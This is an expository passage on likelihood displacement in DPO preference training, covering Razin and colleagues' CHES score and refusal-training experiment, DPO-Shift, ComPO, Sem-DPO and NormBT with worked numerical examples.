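Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they used DPO to train each model on one prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table shows the average probability of the preferred answer before training and at its lowest point.

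| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |

The large change in the last row is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other rows, probability moves to answers with a different or opposite meaning, even though both answers in the training pair meant roughly the same thing.

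To pick a word, a language model computes a vector from the prompt and takes its dot product with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. A larger dot product makes the word more likely. DPO moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words are similar, their vectors mostly cancel, and the remaining difference may point towards something unrelated.

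A made-up example with two-number vectors shows the effect. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 1), where the first number represents negation. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2), which points away from negation, because "Never" is the more negative word. If training moves the prompt's vector by half that difference, the result for "Yes" rises by 2, the result for "No" stays the same and the result for "Never" falls by 2.5. Starting from probabilities of 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", the model ends up at 53%, 46% and 0.3%. (Real training also changes the words' own vectors, which helps "No".)

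### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which pairs will cause displacement. As a language model reads a response, it computes a hidden vector at each token. Let H_a be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and H_b the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H_a · H_b − ‖H_a‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, but with sums of hidden vectors in place of gradients. Its derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely, and it replaces varying coefficients with 1.

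The CHES score depends on which response was preferred, so it is not a similarity in the ordinary sense. Suppose H_a has length 10, H_b has length 12 and the cosine between them is 0.95. The score is 114 − 100 = 14 if the annotator preferred response a, and 114 − 144 = −30 if the annotator preferred response b. Two identical responses score zero. The highest scores therefore go to pairs in which the rejected response's vector is longer than the preferred response's and points in nearly the same direction. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often the longer text in such pairs.

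To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained three models on each subset with DPO. The subsets fell in exactly the same order by score as by displacement. Preferred responses became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring pairs and more likely after training on the lowest-scoring ones.

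In the same test, neither edit distance nor the dot product of the two responses' last hidden vectors predicted displacement, although earlier work had linked it to edit distance. For almost every subset chosen by these measures, the preferred responses became more likely on average. A developer therefore can't find the pairs that cause displacement just by looking for texts with few edits between them.

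### When training on refusals reduced refusals

In their best-known experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. A reward model chose between those, and picking the winner at random gave similar results.

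Training made the models less safe. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. The fall was similar on held-out requests. Most of the labels did not indicate whether to refuse, but lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of other refusals, and compliant answers became more likely. Refusal rates also dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant responses.

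They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. Training on these pairs increased the refusal rate, and it worked better than training on all the data with an added loss term that directly rewards the preferred response. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is drastic, and the CHES score may not have been necessary. It mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one compliant response, which the judge model's labels already identified. The experiment is strong evidence that pairs with no relevant difference can do real damage in DPO, but weaker evidence for using CHES on general chat data, where Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless.

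### Remedies that keep the pairs

Later methods change how DPO treats the rejected response instead of discarding pairs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's term in the loss by a number f just below 1:

L = −log σ( β log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − f β log( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ) )

The step then moves along g_a − f g_b, which weakens the push against the rejected response. In the middle row of the gradient table, the preferred response's log-probability fell by 0.35. With f = 0.95 it would fall by 0.28, and with f = 0.7 it would rise by 0.06. However, the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities would grow by only 0.51 or 0.28, respectively, instead of 0.55. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off arises whenever the two gradients point in broadly similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is long enough. On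 the UltraFeedback test set, the dot product of the gradients was positive for 71% of pairs.

In one example of a similar pair from UltraFeedback, both responses are the single word "Female." Ordinary DPO makes no update on this pair. With f = 0.95, the step is 0.05 g_a, so the pair acts as a weak demonstration that makes the answer more likely.

Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of f, some of which changed during training. On MT-Bench, a test that scores chat responses out of 10, the results for a few of them were:

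| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

The best setting differs between the models, and picking the best of 16 after the fact exaggerates the benefit. DPO-Shift keeps the preferred responses more likely than DPO does. With f = 0.95, its perplexity on them was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, or typical per-token probabilities of 22% and 5%. But Llama with the same f scored slightly below DPO on MT-Bench, so a higher probability for the preferred responses didn't guarantee better output. Setting f to 1.05 made the model produce unreadable text.

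In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set aside pairs whose two responses have nearly equal log-probabilities under the reference model. They call these pairs "noisy", but the labels may be correct, and equally probable responses can be very different texts, such as two unrelated poems.

Leaving these pairs out of DPO made almost no difference. Across four models, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose or fell by about 0.3 points or less. This suggests that filtering, which worked in the refusal experiment, doesn't help with ordinary chat data, at least with this simpler measure.

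The paper's own method, ComPO, then makes a further pass over 100 of the pairs. It tries many small random changes to the model's output layer, records which ones make the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and combines the results into a single step. Because a change must do both to count as a success, the method directly targets displacement.

ComPO raised the four win rates by 1.3 to 3.2 points over ordinary DPO, but some of that gain is luck. The reported 26.2% for one Mistral model was the best of five runs, which averaged 25.0%, against 24.1% for DPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the same model scored 10.5% with ComPO and 14.4% with DPO.

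Researchers were still working on displacement in 2026. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against a rejected response that is already very improbable. *ACPO* (2026) scales down the rejected response's reward in models that handle images and text, much as DPO-Shift does for text. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

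### Weights from the distance to the prompt

Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, also weight DPO pairs by an embedding distance, but not by the distance between the two responses. Their language model rewrites a user's request for an image, such as a short description of a scene, into a prompt that produces a better picture. For each request, the model writes candidate prompts, an image generator draws a picture from each, and an automatic scorer decides which candidate wins. The weight on the pair is

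weight = exp( −α × d(x, a) )

where x is the user's original request, a is the preferred rewritten prompt and d is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. The rejected prompt doesn't enter the formula. With α = 8, a preferred prompt at a distance of 0.1 from the request gets a weight of 0.45, and one at a distance of 0.3 gets 0.09.

Sem-DPO's weighting is meant to keep an attractive image that doesn't match the request from counting as a success. A winning rewrite gets a low weight if it has drifted from the request and a high weight if it is faithful, however similar the losing rewrite is to it. Sem-DPO therefore isn't evidence for or against discounting near-duplicate pairs.

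With a Qwen model as the rewriter, pictures matched users' requests 2–7% better than under ordinary DPO on three sets of prompts, though the paper's headline figure is 8–12%. Of the two automatic scores for human preference, one rose by 6–10% and the other by 1–3%. Pictures matched requests best at α = 4, and values of 10 or more made all the scores worse because the weights left too little training signal.

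The idea suits tasks whose output should mean the same as the input, such as rewriting or summarising. It could backfire for question answering, since a response that merely repeats the question would be closest to the input.

### Why strengthen close pairs in one model and remove them from another?

NormBT gives close pairs more weight, while the CHES filter removes pairs with high similarity. The two methods appear to contradict each other, but they address different failures in different models:

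| | NormBT | CHES filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | A reward model | A language model, with DPO |
| Failure | The score gap of a close pair grows too slowly | The preferred response loses probability |
| Measure | Distance between two final-layer vectors | A directional score based on the hidden vectors at every token |
| Remedy | A larger update | No update |

A strong update would help a reward model separate the two solutions of 3x + 12 = 3 that differ by a minus sign. Widening the gap between their scores doesn't require any other response's score to change. In DPO, training on the same pair could lower the probability of both solutions and raise that of some third answer. A developer might therefore use the pair to train the reward model but leave it out of DPO.

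Applying NormBT's weight to DPO would be a mistake if the pair already causes displacement, because a positive weight multiplies both changes in log-probability and can't reverse the sign of either. In the middle row of the gradient table, a weight of 4 would increase the fall in the preferred response's log-probability from 0.35 to 1.40, and a weight of 0.1 would reduce it to 0.035. To make that log-probability rise, the developer has to change the balance between the preferred and rejected terms, as DPO-Shift does, or add a separate term that rewards the preferred response.

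Even in a reward model, a larger update for close pairs helps only if their labels are correct, and annotators can easily miss a small difference. Suppose a model scores both responses in each pair equally, so that every error is 0.5. One pair has a distance of 0.5 and a 60% chance of a correct label, and another has a distance of 5 and a 90% chance. The running mean is again 2.

| | Ordinary loss | NormBT |
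|---|---|---|
| Size of update, close pair | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Size of update, distant pair | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Expected share of the total that goes the wrong way | 13% | 25% |

NormBT quadruples the close pair's update whether its label is right or wrong, so the expected share of updating that goes in the wrong direction doubles. If both labels had a 90% chance of being correct, that share would be 10% under either loss, and NormBT would improve the balance between the pairs without raising it.

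Xie and colleagues' data were closer to the favourable case. They removed pairs with identical ratings, and most of the remaining pairs came from human annotation or careful curation. They caution that datasets with more noise or more near-duplicates may need additional handling, but they didn't test one, so it is unknown how much label noise it takes before NormBT starts to do harm.
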